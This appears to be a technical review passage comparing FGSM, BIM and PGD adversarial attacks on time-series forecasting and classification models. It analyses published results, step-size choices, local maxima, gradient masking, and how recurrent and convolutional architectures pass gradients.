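Because BIM's steps could only just reach the edge of the box, it could match FGSM exactly only if the gradient signs hardly ever changed, which suggests that the model was nearly linear inside the box. PGD increased the error 69% as much as BIM did. If PGD moves readings 75% as far as BIM, its increase on a linear model would be between 56% and 75% of BIM's. The 56% applies when the attack's effect is large compared with the clean errors, because the squared error then grows with the square of the movement.

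Su and colleagues also tested the attacks under the rule that a reading must have the same altered value in every window that includes it. They describe PGD as stronger and more reliable than BIM, but with these settings it was the weakest of the three attacks in all 12 combinations of dataset and model. Averaged over the four models, PGD raised the mean squared error by 4.6% on electricity-transformer data, 5.4% on electricity consumption and 1.9% on traffic, compared with 6.3%, 7.5% and 3.1% for BIM.

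The same experiments show a limit of the linear argument. FGSM is optimal for a linear model with one output, but TimesNet predicted 96 time steps at once, and a change that increases the error at one step may reduce it at another. FGSM and BIM tied, but neither found the most damaging perturbation within the budget. An FGSM variant that used the gradient of the absolute error instead of the squared error did more damage, raising the mean squared error by 103.66%.

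### The reach other studies chose

For budgets of 16 grey levels or more, the formula that Kurakin and colleagues used to set the number of steps gives BIM four more than it needs to reach the edge of the box. Each step in the wrong direction costs two, one to take and one to undo, so a value can go the wrong way twice and still reach the edge. Krishan and colleagues used the same formula for time series, but most of the other studies left no margin:

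| Study | ε | α | K | Reach divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | 16 grey levels | 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Mode and Hoque | 0.2 | 0.001 | 200 | 1 |
| Krishan and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.01 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Luo and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.001 | 50 | 1 |
| Su and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 |
| Baronov and colleagues | 0.3–0.4 | ε/10 to ε | 10 | 1 to 10 |
| Galib and Bashyal | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1–0.2 | Not stated for the attacks; 5 in training | 1.7 to 10, if K = 5 |

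Luo and colleagues write that the step size times the number of steps, α × K, should usually equal the budget ε. This rule also keeps their attack within its budget, because their printed formula for BIM clips each new point to within ε of the previous point, not the original. A step smaller than ε never triggers that clipping, so only the number of steps limits the total change.

BIM needs a total step length Kα of at least ε to reach the edge of the allowed perturbation range, while PGD may need up to 2ε because it starts at a random point within that range. A study that gives both attacks the same α and K, with Kα = ε, therefore favours BIM on a nearly linear model.

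An iterative attack with enough reach can still change fewer predictions than FGSM. Baronov and colleagues compared FGSM with iterated FGSM on nine combinations of dataset and classifier, and the iterated version changed more predictions in eight. The exception was an LSTM trained on PowerCons, a dataset of household electricity use. FGSM changed 36.1% of the LSTM's predictions, and the iterated attack changed 11.3%. This gap cannot occur with a linear model if both attacks have the same budget and the reach is at least ε. The two attacks may have had different budgets within the stated range of 0.3 to 0.4, or the loss may have been too curved for the iterative attack to follow.

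### Do these rules explain the 2023 results?

Galib and Bashyal tuned each attack separately but do not report the settings used for each result, so the explanations below are inferences from the published error figures.

A useful way to compare these figures is to divide the increase in RMSE under BIM or PGD by the increase under FGSM. Using averages over the seven models, the ratios are:

| Dataset | BIM's increase relative to FGSM's | PGD's increase relative to FGSM's |
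|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 100% | 67% |
| Wind Speed | 100% | 71% |
| Humidity | 101% | 83% |
| Hurricane | 76% | 81% |
| Power Consumption | 30% | 76% |

The three weather datasets show the pattern expected of a nearly linear model. FGSM and BIM tie, and PGD trails them by about the amount expected when its reach is close to ε. The percentages are approximate because of rounding.

However, this explanation holds only if PGD took very few steps. Five steps of at least 0.1 give a reach of at least 0.5, 1.7 times the largest budget in the stated range. PGD's average movement would then be at least 97% of the budget, and reversed signs would probably not account for the rest of the gap. But the five steps are reported for adversarial training, and the attacks may have used fewer.

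The Power Consumption results are harder to explain. With equal budgets and five steps, BIM could have reached the edge of the box whatever the exact values of ε and α, and on a nearly linear model it would have tied with FGSM. Instead, BIM increased RMSE by only 30% as much as FGSM did.

Unequal budgets could produce such a result. If FGSM had ε = 0.3 and BIM had ε = 0.1, the two ends of the stated range, BIM would do about a third as much damage as FGSM on a linear model. But tuning for maximum damage would have put both attacks at 0.3, because a larger ε always does more damage on a nearly linear model. Galib and Bashyal do not say what they tuned for.

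Another possibility is that BIM and PGD effectively took only one step. With α = ε = 0.1, BIM would then be identical to FGSM, as it seems to be on the weather data, and PGD would fall short of FGSM. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, BIM would move each value one third as far as FGSM, as the Power Consumption results suggest.

PGD could still beat BIM in that case, because its random start already moves the forecast. If only the latest reading matters and the clean residual is near zero, a random start followed by one step of ε/3 gives on average 78% of FGSM's error. If all 23 readings matter equally, it gives about 40%. The observed 76% is between these two values.

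Galib and Bashyal might have chosen a single step, or their code might have contained the error in Mode and Hoque's printed listing, which limits BIM's total change to α. They cite that study, but they describe BIM correctly, and nothing in their paper shows that their code had this error.

The Eye State results also count against the single-step explanation. On a two-label linear classifier, one PGD step from one random start would on average move the score no further than one BIM step. But PGD lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points and BIM by 6. Either the attacks must have had different settings on this dataset, or the classifiers must have been far from linear.

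Galib and Bashyal suggest that BIM was weak because it starts from the original input. The starting point cannot explain why FGSM did better, because FGSM also starts there and BIM's first step has the same direction. On a nearly linear model, starting from the original input usually works better than a random start once the reach is at least ε.

The Temperature results also cast doubt on the stated budgets. If a forecaster follows the temperature closely, raising all 23 readings by 0.1 should raise its forecast by about 0.1. FGSM does at least as much damage as this uniform shift on a nearly linear model, so an ε of at least 0.1 should produce an RMSE above 0.1. The published values are 0.07 for the CNN-LSTM, 0.10 for the stacked LSTM and 0.09 for the other five models. Perhaps ε and RMSE were in different units, or the forecasts responded less than proportionally to such large changes.

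### Does equal ε mean equal change?

Two attacks with the same ε can change the series by very different amounts. One measure of the actual change is the average absolute change over all values. Another is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, which gives more weight to large changes.

FGSM moves every value with a non-zero gradient by exactly ε. In a window of 23 values with ε = 0.1, the mean absolute change is 0.1 and the L2 distance is 0.48, and no attack with the same limit per value can exceed either figure. BIM and PGD can change some values by less than ε. When Baronov and colleagues trained a network to imitate iterated FGSM, they let its output take any value between −ε and ε, because a network restricted to the two extremes could not have reproduced the perturbations.

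The four-value example shows how differently the attacks can use the same budget:

| Attack (ε = 0.1, α = 0.01) | Error | Mean absolute change | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| BIM, 5 steps | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| BIM, 10 steps | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| PGD from (0.02, −0.09, 0.06, −0.04), 10 steps | 0.091 | 0.068 | 0.154 |
| PGD from (0.02, −0.09, 0.06, −0.04), 20 steps | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
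| PGD from (−0.08, 0, 0, 0), 20 steps | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

BIM with five steps does exactly what FGSM would do with ε = 0.05. It looks weaker than FGSM at the same nominal budget, but it causes the same error for the same amount of change. PGD after a sign reversal changes the series as much as FGSM does but causes a third less error.

Studies also define the budget differently. In Su and colleagues' study, ε = 0.1 lets each reading move by up to 10% of its own value, so a large reading can move much further than a small one and a reading of zero cannot move at all. In most of the other studies, the same ε lets every reading move by up to 0.1 in scaled units.

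Judging whether BIM is "stealthier" than FGSM requires comparing how much each attack actually changes the series, not only their budgets. Small steps do not by themselves keep the result close to the original. On a linear model, BIM ends at exactly the same point as FGSM with the same budget if BIM's step size times its number of steps is at least that budget. Mode and Hoque, however, write that BIM's examples are closer to the original series because BIM adds its perturbations iteratively, and Luo and colleagues make a similar claim for aircraft data.

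Iteration reduces the total change only if BIM stops early or some values reverse direction. With Mode and Hoque's 200 steps of 0.001, for example, a value that moves up in 150 steps and down in 50 ends 0.1 from its start, half the budget. If many values did this, BIM changed the series less than FGSM and still did more damage, which would be a real advantage.

Mode and Hoque's plot of one input variable, reactive power, is consistent with this, because the series attacked with BIM stays close to the original. But a single variable is weak evidence, and the mean absolute change over all the inputs would be a better test. A smaller change is also not necessarily harder to see. Baronov and colleagues found that both FGSM and its iterated version often left visible high-frequency artefacts in the series.

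## When does an iterative attack get stuck, and how can one tell?

An iterative attack can end at a low loss even when its steps add up to enough distance to reach the edge of the box. Each step moves uphill, so the attack stops making progress at the first peak it reaches, even if the loss is higher elsewhere in the box. FGSM takes one gradient step straight to the edge, where the loss may be higher or lower than at that peak. Other iterative attacks fail because their steps are too large, their gradients are zero or random, or their code contains a mistake.

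### A loss with two peaks

Suppose an attacker can change a single value by up to ε = 0.1 in either direction. As the change goes from −0.1 to +0.04, the loss rises, passing 1.0 at no change and reaching 1.6 at +0.04. It then falls to 1.3 at +0.07 and rises to 2.0 at +0.1. Straight lines connect these points.

The gradient at the clean value is positive, so FGSM moves to +0.1 and reaches a loss of 2.0. BIM climbs in small steps to +0.04, where the gradient changes sign, and stays there with a loss of about 1.6. Extra steps don't help, because the gradient is negative past +0.04 and any step beyond it is reversed by the next. This point is a local maximum, where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby but not the highest in the box.

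FGSM reaches the higher loss here by chance, because it takes its full step without evaluating the loss at the end point. If the loss at the right edge were 1.1 instead of 2.0, FGSM would overshoot the peak and reach only 1.1, while BIM would still reach 1.6. Overshooting may also explain why, in Mode and Hoque's experiments, RMSE rose little under FGSM as ε grew but kept rising under BIM. Mode and Hoque attribute the difference to FGSM changing every reading by the full ε at once.

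When the loss at the edge is 2.0, PGD reaches that higher peak only if its random start falls between +0.07 and +0.1. That stretch is 15% of the box, so a single run with small steps has a 15% chance of reaching 2.0 and otherwise ends near 1.6, for an average of 1.66. Over many windows with this loss curve, FGSM would therefore rank first, PGD second and BIM last, which is the order Galib and Bashyal describe.

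If each random start has a 15% chance of reaching the higher peak, ten starts reach it about 80% of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁰), and twenty reach it about 96% of the time. These figures assume that the attacker keeps the run with the highest loss. If the code returns the last run instead, the chance stays at 15% however many restarts it makes.

Restarts help less when many values have this problem at once. Suppose all 23 values in a window have the same two-peaked curve and their losses add up. FGSM reaches a total loss of 46 and BIM 36.8. A random start typically places only three or four of the 23 values on the final rise, so one PGD run averages about 38, and the best of ten about 39. The example is artificial. Mądry and colleagues' results from 100,000 random starts suggest that such cases are uncommon in image classifiers, but a handful of restarts cannot rule them out.

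One precaution that takes little extra compute is to start one more run from the point FGSM reaches and keep the highest loss from any step of any run, including the starting point. The resulting loss is then never lower than FGSM's.

### Steps that are too large

On the same curve, BIM's result depends heavily on its step size. In every row below, the steps add up to more than ε, so BIM could reach the edge of the box.

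| Attack | Final change | Final loss | Highest loss on the way | Final loss if the edge value is 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | +0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| BIM, 40 steps of 0.003 | +0.042 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.58 |
| BIM, 10 steps of 0.03 | +0.06 | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.40 |
| BIM, 10 steps of 0.05 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| BIM, 10 steps of 0.08 | +0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

With steps of 0.05, BIM jumps over the peak to +0.05, where the slope is negative, then back to 0, where it is positive. After ten steps it is back at the clean value, whereas after nine or eleven the loss would have been 1.5. If the attack keeps the best point from the whole run instead of the last one, the result no longer depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

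With steps of 0.08, BIM happens to cross the dip and reach the higher peak, but it fails completely when the edge value is 1.1. No single step size is best for both curves.

Galib and Bashyal used step sizes of 0.1 to 0.2, which ranged from a third of the budget to twice the budget. Steps that long are more likely to jump back and forth than to get caught on a small peak. If α equals ε and the gradient reverses at the edge, BIM alternates between FGSM's result and the clean input.

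### Flat losses and random gradients

None of the three attacks can move a value whose gradient is exactly zero. A very small gradient is no problem unless rounding or clipping in the software turns it into zero, which can happen when a classifier is almost certain of the correct label. The gradient can also be zero in a forecaster whose last layer limits the output. For example, if a model of electricity demand replaces negative forecasts with zero, small changes to the input have no effect on those forecasts.

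If the loss is flat at the clean input, neither FGSM nor BIM can move, so this flatness cannot explain why one beats the other. PGD may still make progress because it starts from a different point. FGSM gains an advantage only if the flat region lies between the clean input and the edge of the allowed perturbation range, where BIM's small steps can land in it and stop while FGSM's single large step passes over it.

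Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, can also disrupt an attack. Software normally turns it off for testing, but if it stays on during an attack, every gradient comes from a slightly different network and some gradient signs are wrong.

However, dropout is a poor explanation for an FGSM lead. Suppose dropout leaves each gradient sign right 70% of the time on a nearly linear model. FGSM then moves a value by ε in the right direction 70% of the time and in the wrong direction otherwise, for an average net movement of 40% of the budget. BIM with ten steps of ε/10 also averages 40%. With 100 such steps, the errors largely cancel and BIM averages about 93%, so random gradients should favour a long iterative attack over FGSM.

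Some models are deliberately random at test time, and switching the randomness off would change the model. For these, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends averaging the gradient over many random draws before each step, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

### Mistakes in the code

Mode and Hoque's printed algorithm for BIM does not accumulate its steps. The one that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues printed a year earlier does.

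Mode and Hoque's results make it very unlikely that their code had the error. With α = 0.001 and ε = 0.2, code that never accumulated its steps would change each reading by 1/200 as much as FGSM. On a nearly linear model, the increase in RMSE would shrink by about the same factor. Instead, BIM increased RMSE by 1.3 to 2.2 times as much as FGSM did. Kandi's automated index of their code, *adversarial-MTSR*, lists functions that seem to come from CleverHans, the attack library that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues adapted, but it doesn't show the update rule.

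Library defaults can also change what an attack does. *Gradient-based attacks*, a documentation page for an older version of the Foolbox attack library, describes an iterative attack that by default uses no random start and stops as soon as it succeeds. Stopping early does not affect the classifier's accuracy under attack, because the label is already wrong, but it leaves the loss lower than it could be, so a comparison of average losses would understate the attack. The page also lists BIM, PGD and FGSMᵏ as names for this method, so the name in a paper may not show whether the attack had a random start.

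### Which answer does the attack push away from?

When the attacker uses the model's own forecast as the target y instead of the true value, FGSM and BIM leave the input unchanged, because the gradient of the squared error is zero at the clean input. PGD starts from a random point, which changes the forecast slightly, and its later steps push the forecast further in the same direction.

On a linear model, PGD then moves the forecast by the maximum amount if its steps can cover enough distance, but upwards or downwards at random. In the earlier example, where the residual was 0.02 and the attack could move the forecast by 0.1, the error would be either 0.12 or 0.08. PGD would look far stronger than FGSM and BIM only because those two left the input unchanged.

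FGSM might still appear to work in practice. If rounding makes the stored forecast differ from the recomputed one by a millionth, the gradient is tiny but not zero. The sign function turns it into a full-sized step in a direction that depends on the rounding error.

Classifiers don't have the zero-gradient problem, because the cross-entropy still has a slope unless the model is completely certain. When no label is given, CleverHans' *attacks module* uses the model's prediction. This is the same as using the true label when the prediction is correct, but otherwise the attack pushes the model away from a wrong answer and may correct the error.

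This probably happened in Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' experiments, which they ran "without using the test labels". On DiatomSizeReduction, the archive's smallest dataset, their published results show that accuracy rose from 30.1% to 46.7% under FGSM and to 34.6% under BIM. About 70% of the clean predictions were wrong, and FGSM must have corrected at least about 24% of those errors to produce the increase.

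The results for datasets with only two labels provide stronger evidence. There, an attack on the predicted label that changes every prediction makes all the correct answers wrong and all the wrong answers correct. A clean accuracy of 80% becomes 20%, for example. An equally successful attack that used the true labels would leave an accuracy of 0%. On seven two-label datasets, accuracy on clean data and accuracy under BIM add up to exactly 100%:

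| Dataset | Clean | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeetleFly | 85.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Ham | 80.0% | 21.0% | 20.0% |
| Herring | 64.1% | 43.8% | 35.9% |
| MiddlePhalanxOutlineCorrect | 80.5% | 29.8% | 19.5% |
| Strawberry | 96.2% | 21.9% | 3.8% |
| Wine | 61.1% | 38.9% | 38.9% |
| yoga | 87.2% | 45.4% | 12.8% |

One such match could be a coincidence, but seven almost certainly mean that BIM changed every prediction. On Wine, both attacks left accuracy at 38.9%, the lowest either could have reached using the predicted labels, even though that figure looks like a partial success.

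The choice of label might explain the four datasets on which FGSM did slightly more damage than BIM. The ResNet's clean accuracy on them was between 60.9% and 79.8%, so it made many errors that an attack could correct. BIM may have changed at least as many predictions as FGSM but corrected a few more. Counting changed predictions instead of measuring accuracy would show whether it did.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

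If the settings, code and labels are all correct, the remaining possible cause is gradient masking. It matters most when testing defences, since a model can seem robust only because the attack is failing.

Athalye and colleagues studied nine image-classifier defences accepted at the 2018 machine-learning conference ICLR. Seven relied on misleading or unusable gradients. Some used operations without a proper gradient, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradients vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

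They list five signs that a model's gradients may be misleading an attack:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not always succeed.
- Random sampling finds damaging inputs that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

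They suggest that when a one-step attack beats an iterative one, the iterative attack has probably got stuck at a local optimum, as BIM does on the two-peaked curve.

Galib and Bashyal's results show this sign, but that alone is weak evidence of masking. Athalye and colleagues ran iterative attacks for 100 to 10,000 steps, as many as each needed to converge. If an iterative attack takes too few steps, or starts at a random point and can't move far enough from it, FGSM can do more damage even on a linear model, which has no misleading gradients. On Power Consumption, BIM did less than half as much damage as FGSM to each of the seven models, although their architectures differ widely. The settings, the code or the data are more likely to have caused this than seven separate cases of masking.

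Masking can also make FGSM look weak instead of strong. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), Gomes tested image classifiers with several attacks. One network, trained on FGSM examples with a large budget, had 71% accuracy on clean images, 77% under FGSM and 0% under PGD. The loss of masked networks like this one rose sharply near the clean image and then quickly fell, so FGSM stepped past the inputs that would have fooled them.

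Accuracy with another defence, Adversarial Interpolation, was 91.5% on clean images, 76% under FGSM, 73.5% under PGD and 39% under AutoAttack. PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM, as it should, but each lowered it only about a third as much as AutoAttack did.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues found a clearer counterexample to the checklist, which they describe in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022). They studied a defence that adds random noise inside an image classifier, and which shows none of the five signs. They attacked each image with ten steps of PGD and five restarts, first with ordinary gradients and then with gradients averaged over 25 random draws. All the networks in this comparison had also had adversarial training:

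| Network (budget 4/255) | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.1% | 61.7% | 50.9% | not needed |
| With noise in the weights, one level per channel | 82.5% | 72.7% | 60.4% | 42.6% |

When PGD used ordinary gradients, the noise seemed to raise accuracy under attack by more than nine points, but when it used averaged gradients, the noisy network was eight points less accurate than the one without noise. The apparent robustness had come from gradients too noisy for PGD to follow. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, but warn that this may not catch every case.

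A one-step attack that beats an iterative one is a good reason to investigate, but the usual result, in which the iterative attack is stronger, does not prove that the iterative attack is working well.

### Finding the cause

Two quick tests of the code should come first. BIM with one step and α = ε must produce exactly the same series as FGSM. With several smaller steps, BIM must move some values more than α from their original values. If it doesn't, each step probably starts from the original series rather than from the previous step's result.

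The next test is to record the loss after every step. This is most useful for windows where FGSM did better than the iterative attack, since averaging over all windows can hide the pattern.

| Loss during the attack | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Still rising at the last step | Too few steps | Increase K |
| Jumps between high and low values | Steps too large | Reduce α, keep the best point |
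| Rises, then levels off below FGSM's loss | Local maximum | Restarts, including one from FGSM's result |
| Never changes | Zero gradient, or the model's own forecast as target | Check the target and the output layer |
| Different every time from the same starting point | Dropout or other randomness | Switch it off or average the gradients |

The loss can level off because the attack has found the maximum. On a linear model, this happens when every value has reached the edge of the box. If many values are still inside the box when the loss levels off, a local maximum is more likely.

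Another useful plot shows the loss along the straight line from the clean window to FGSM's result. About twenty evaluations would reveal the dip in the two-peaked example. Gomes similarly plotted the loss along the gradient direction to compare masked and unmasked networks.

An attacker should change the settings one at a time, first increasing K until the loss stops rising. The next step is to reduce α, increasing K to match so that the attack can still move as far. The attacker should then add restarts, keeping the best result for each window. If ten restarts give a much higher loss than one, ten may not be enough, and the attacker should add more until the loss stops rising.

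An attack that adapts its own step size avoids much of this tuning. The best known is APGD, part of AutoAttack. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and continues from the best point so far. On the two-peaked curve, a first step of 0.2 followed by clipping would land on the right edge. The attack stays there if the loss is 2.0, but if the loss is 1.1, the shrinking steps lead back to the peak at +0.04. Parts of AutoAttack work only on classifiers, but APGD can use a forecaster's squared error as its loss.

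The last test is to run an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients. Gomes used SPSA, which estimates the slope from the change in loss between randomly chosen nearby points. If such an attack does more damage than PGD within the same budget, PGD has missed a stronger perturbation.

The budgets need to match, but in published tests they don't always. In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger attacked handwritten-digit classifiers, some of which they had trained with differential privacy. This method clips the training gradients and adds noise to them to protect individual records. On two of the networks trained this way, PGD's success rate levelled off after about ten steps and never reached 100%.

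The Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predicted labels, fooled those two networks on 98.3% and 93.6% of images, but fooled a network with ordinary training on only 19.1%. This suggests gradient masking. In three other networks that Boenisch and colleagues built to show the effect, most of the gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large. The success rates of the Boundary Attack and PGD are not directly comparable, because the two attacks had different limits. PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.3, while the Boundary Attack had a limit of 1 on the total L2 distance, so it could change a few pixels by more than 0.3.

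Random sampling is simpler but much weaker. On a linear forecaster with 23 equally important readings, the best of 100,000 random points in the box would shift the forecast only about half as far as FGSM. So if random sampling does more damage than BIM, something is badly wrong with BIM.

For short windows, one can also compute the loss at every corner of the box, which is impossible for images. FGSM normally ends at a corner, where every value has moved by the full ε. A window of 23 single readings has 2²³ corners, or about 8.4 million, so a computer can evaluate a small forecaster at all of them for a few selected windows. The highest loss among the corners is the exact maximum for a linear model, and a good iterative attack on a nonlinear model should at least match it.

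## Are recurrent models easier to attack than convolutional ones?

Published comparisons don't consistently find either family easier to attack. Galib and Bashyal conclude that the GRU and the simple RNN are the most vulnerable of their seven models. Mode and Hoque found the CNN the most sensitive of their three, but in a 2026 study of building sensors the CNN usually lost less accuracy than the recurrent models. The ranking changes with the data, the budget and the measure of damage. A very fragile model can still respond similarly to single-step and multi-step attacks, so a model's vulnerability doesn't show whether one step does as much damage as many.

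### How the gradient reaches the input of a recurrent model

In a simple RNN, an early reading affects the forecast only through the hidden states that follow it. Backpropagation goes back through these states and multiplies the slopes along the way. The slopes of one hidden state with respect to the previous one form a matrix called a Jacobian. For the update hₜ = tanh(W·xₜ + U·hₜ₋₁ + b), the Jacobian is Jₜ = Dₜ·U, where Dₜ is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of tanh, 1 − hₜ². In a window of n readings, the gradient for reading t is then

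∂L/∂xₜ = ∂L/∂hₙ · Jₙ · Jₙ₋₁ · … · Jₜ₊₁ · Dₜ · W.

In a window of 23 readings, the gradient for the first reading passes through 22 Jacobians. If each multiplied it by 0.8, 0.7% of it would be left. If each multiplied it by 1.1, it would grow about eightfold. A real Jacobian can shrink some directions and stretch others.

Saturation makes the gradient shrink much faster. The tanh curve flattens near −1 and 1, so its slope is close to zero when a hidden state is near either limit. The example below uses an RNN with a single hidden number, U = 0.8, no bias and a starting state of zero. It takes two readings, 0.2 and 0.3, and its forecast is h₂. The two columns differ only in the input weight W.

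| | W = 1 | W = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.197 | 0.964 |
| Forecast, h₂ | 0.428 | 0.999 |
| Slope of tanh at step 1 | 0.961 | 0.071 |
| Slope of tanh at step 2 | 0.816 | 0.0021 |
| Gradient of the forecast for reading 2 | 0.816 | 0.021 |
| Gradient of the forecast for reading 1 | 0.628 | 0.0012 |
| Forecast if both readings fall by 0.3 | −0.080 | −0.544 |
| Forecast if both readings rise by 0.3 | 0.749 | 1.000 |

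With W = 10, the gradient for the first reading is about 500 times smaller than with W = 1, but the saturated model is not more robust. Lowering both readings by 0.3 moves the hidden states out of the flat part of the curve and changes the forecast by 1.54, about 230 times the change estimated from the gradients at the clean window.

FGSM can find this change if it steps in the right direction, because the sign function turns a gradient of 0.0012 into a step as large as it would for a gradient of 0.6. If the true value is 1.0, the forecast is slightly too low, so FGSM lowers both readings and the error grows to 1.54. If the true value is 0.99, the forecast is slightly too high, so FGSM raises both readings and the error grows only from 0.009 to 0.010. BIM moves in the same direction and does no better. With ε = 0.3, a little over a third of PGD's random starts put the forecast below 0.99,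 and from there PGD can push the error above 1.5.

In single-precision arithmetic, which most networks use, tanh rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 9. The computed slope is then exactly zero, and the sign function cannot restore the lost gradient. Rounding errors can also give a tiny gradient the wrong sign, and FGSM then moves the corresponding reading the full distance in the wrong direction.

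FGSM changes every reading by the same amount, so much of its perturbation may fall on readings that hardly matter. If each Jacobian multiplied the gradient by 0.8, the last five readings would account for about two-thirds of the damage to a nearly linear model. Su and colleagues describe an attack, AAIM, that avoids this by masking each time step to estimate its importance, then perturbing only the most important ones.

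### What the gates change

An LSTM gives the gradient a more direct route through its memory cell, which is updated as cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·gₜ, where fₜ is the forget gate, iₜ the input gate and gₜ the new candidate value. Along this route, each step back in time multiplies the gradient only by the forget gate, not by U or the slope of tanh. After 22 steps, 32% of the gradient is left if the forget gate is always 0.95, but only about one four-millionth if it is always 0.5.

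A GRU has a similar route through the part of the old hidden state that it keeps at each step. In both models, the gates also depend on the readings and the previous state, which adds terms to the full gradient.

Gates can therefore make early readings easier to attack by preserving their influence. They can also make the gradient change sign. If raising a reading increases gₜ but closes the input gate, the product iₜ·gₜ may rise at first and then fall, so a full FGSM step could overshoot the peak. The gradient cannot change sign in the two-step RNN above, because its forecast always rises when either reading rises. A larger RNN has weights of both signs, so its gradients can change sign even without gates.

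### Filters, ReLU and pooling

In a CNN, the gradient passes through the same number of layers to reach the first reading as the last. A filter of width three covers most readings at three positions, and a reading's gradient is the sum of the contributions from those positions. After three layers of these filters without pooling, each position depends on seven consecutive readings, and later layers combine the positions into a forecast.

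Two common operations, ReLU and max pooling, can block the gradient completely. ReLU, the usual non-linear function in a CNN, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Max pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values and sends the gradient back to that value alone, whereas average pooling divides the gradient among all of them.

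A CNN of this kind is exactly linear as long as no ReLU switches on or off and the same element stays the largest in each pool. If either condition fails, the gradient can change abruptly. For example, a tiny CNN could forecast that the next rise in a series will equal the largest recent one. Its filter (−1, 1) computes the change between neighbouring readings, ReLU removes the falls, and max pooling keeps the largest rise. For the window (0.40, 0.52, 0.60), the rises are 0.12 and 0.08, so the forecast is 0.12.

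If the true value is 0.15, an attack has to lower the forecast to increase the error. With ε = 0.1, FGSM raises the first reading, lowers the second, and leaves the third unchanged because its gradient is zero, which gives (0.50, 0.42, 0.60). The first rise disappears, but the second grows to 0.18 and becomes the new forecast, so the error is still 0.03.

BIM recomputes the gradient whenever the other rise becomes larger. After ten steps of 0.02, the window is (0.50, 0.52, 0.50), which lowers the forecast to 0.02 and increases the error to 0.13.

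### When one step is enough

FGSM and BIM always tie on a linear model if BIM's steps can reach the edge of the box, but they can also tie on a curved model. If none of the loss gradients changes sign or becomes zero inside the box, both attacks move each reading to the same edge, and FGSM finds the largest loss in the box, however much the slopes vary. So if BIM can reach the edge and does better than FGSM, at least one gradient has changed sign along the way.

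One step is most likely to suffice for a CNN when the budget is too small to change many ReLU activation states or max-pooling selections. For a recurrent model, it is most likely to suffice when the gate values barely change and the inputs to tanh stay near zero, where its slope is nearly constant (between 0.79 and 1 for inputs from −0.5 to 0.5). A larger budget makes it more likely that gradient signs will change in both families, and the trained weights matter as much as the type of layer.

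### Are the GRU and RNN the most vulnerable?

The answer depends first on how one measures vulnerability. On a nearly linear forecaster, an attack increases each error by roughly ε times the model's total sensitivity (the sum of its absolute slopes). Suppose two models both have a total sensitivity of 1, with clean errors of 0.01 and 0.04. With ε = 0.1, their errors grow to 0.11 and 0.14. The second model looks more vulnerable if we compare the final errors, but the first does if we compare relative growth, which is 11-fold against 3.5-fold. The increase in error is the fairest measure of sensitivity here because it is 0.1 for both models, which are equally sensitive.

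On Power Consumption, FGSM raised the GRU's RMSE from 0.02 to 0.28 and the RNN's from 0.02 to 0.27. These are among the worst results, but the ConvLSTM's RMSE rose by the same amount as the GRU's. The LSTM's RMSE rose from 0.03 to 0.26, which is nearly as high but only about nine times its clean error, compared with 14 times for the GRU.

The ratios are very imprecise because the clean errors are small and rounded. The GRU's could be anything from 11 to 19.

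The table below averages Galib and Bashyal's FGSM results over the five forecasting datasets and adds the drop in accuracy on Eye State.

| Model | RMSE under FGSM | Increase in RMSE | RMSE relative to clean | Accuracy drop on Eye State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.180 | 0.110 | 3.9 times | 23 points |
| Stacked LSTM | 0.176 | 0.104 | 3.6 times | 20 points |
| GRU | 0.202 | 0.148 | 7.6 times | 22 points |
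| RNN | 0.198 | 0.142 | 6.0 times | 10 points |
| CNN | 0.190 | 0.128 | 5.3 times | 11 points |
| CNN-LSTM | 0.232 | 0.114 | 3.3 times | 22 points |
| ConvLSTM | 0.196 | 0.136 | 5.6 times | 18 points |

For forecasting, the average increases in error support the claim that recurrent models are easier to attack than convolutional ones. The GRU has the largest increase and the RNN the second largest under FGSM, BIM and PGD. But the CNN-LSTM has the highest RMSE after the attack, mainly because it already forecast hurricanes poorly without one. It also has the lowest ratio of attacked to clean error, so it can look like the most or the least vulnerable of the seven models, depending on the measure.

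The GRU's high average ratio depends heavily on the Temperature and Wind Speed datasets, where its clean RMSE is only 0.01 and its ratio is nine. Its results on the two are identical and may come from the same experiment, in which case the average counts one result twice.

The Eye State results contradict the claim about the RNN. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 65%, the smallest drop of the seven models. The LSTM's accuracy fell the most, from 82% to 59%, though the CNN-LSTM ended lowest, at 54%. The RNN had fewer correct answers to lose because it was the least accurate model before the attack, but it still ended up more accurate than the LSTM.

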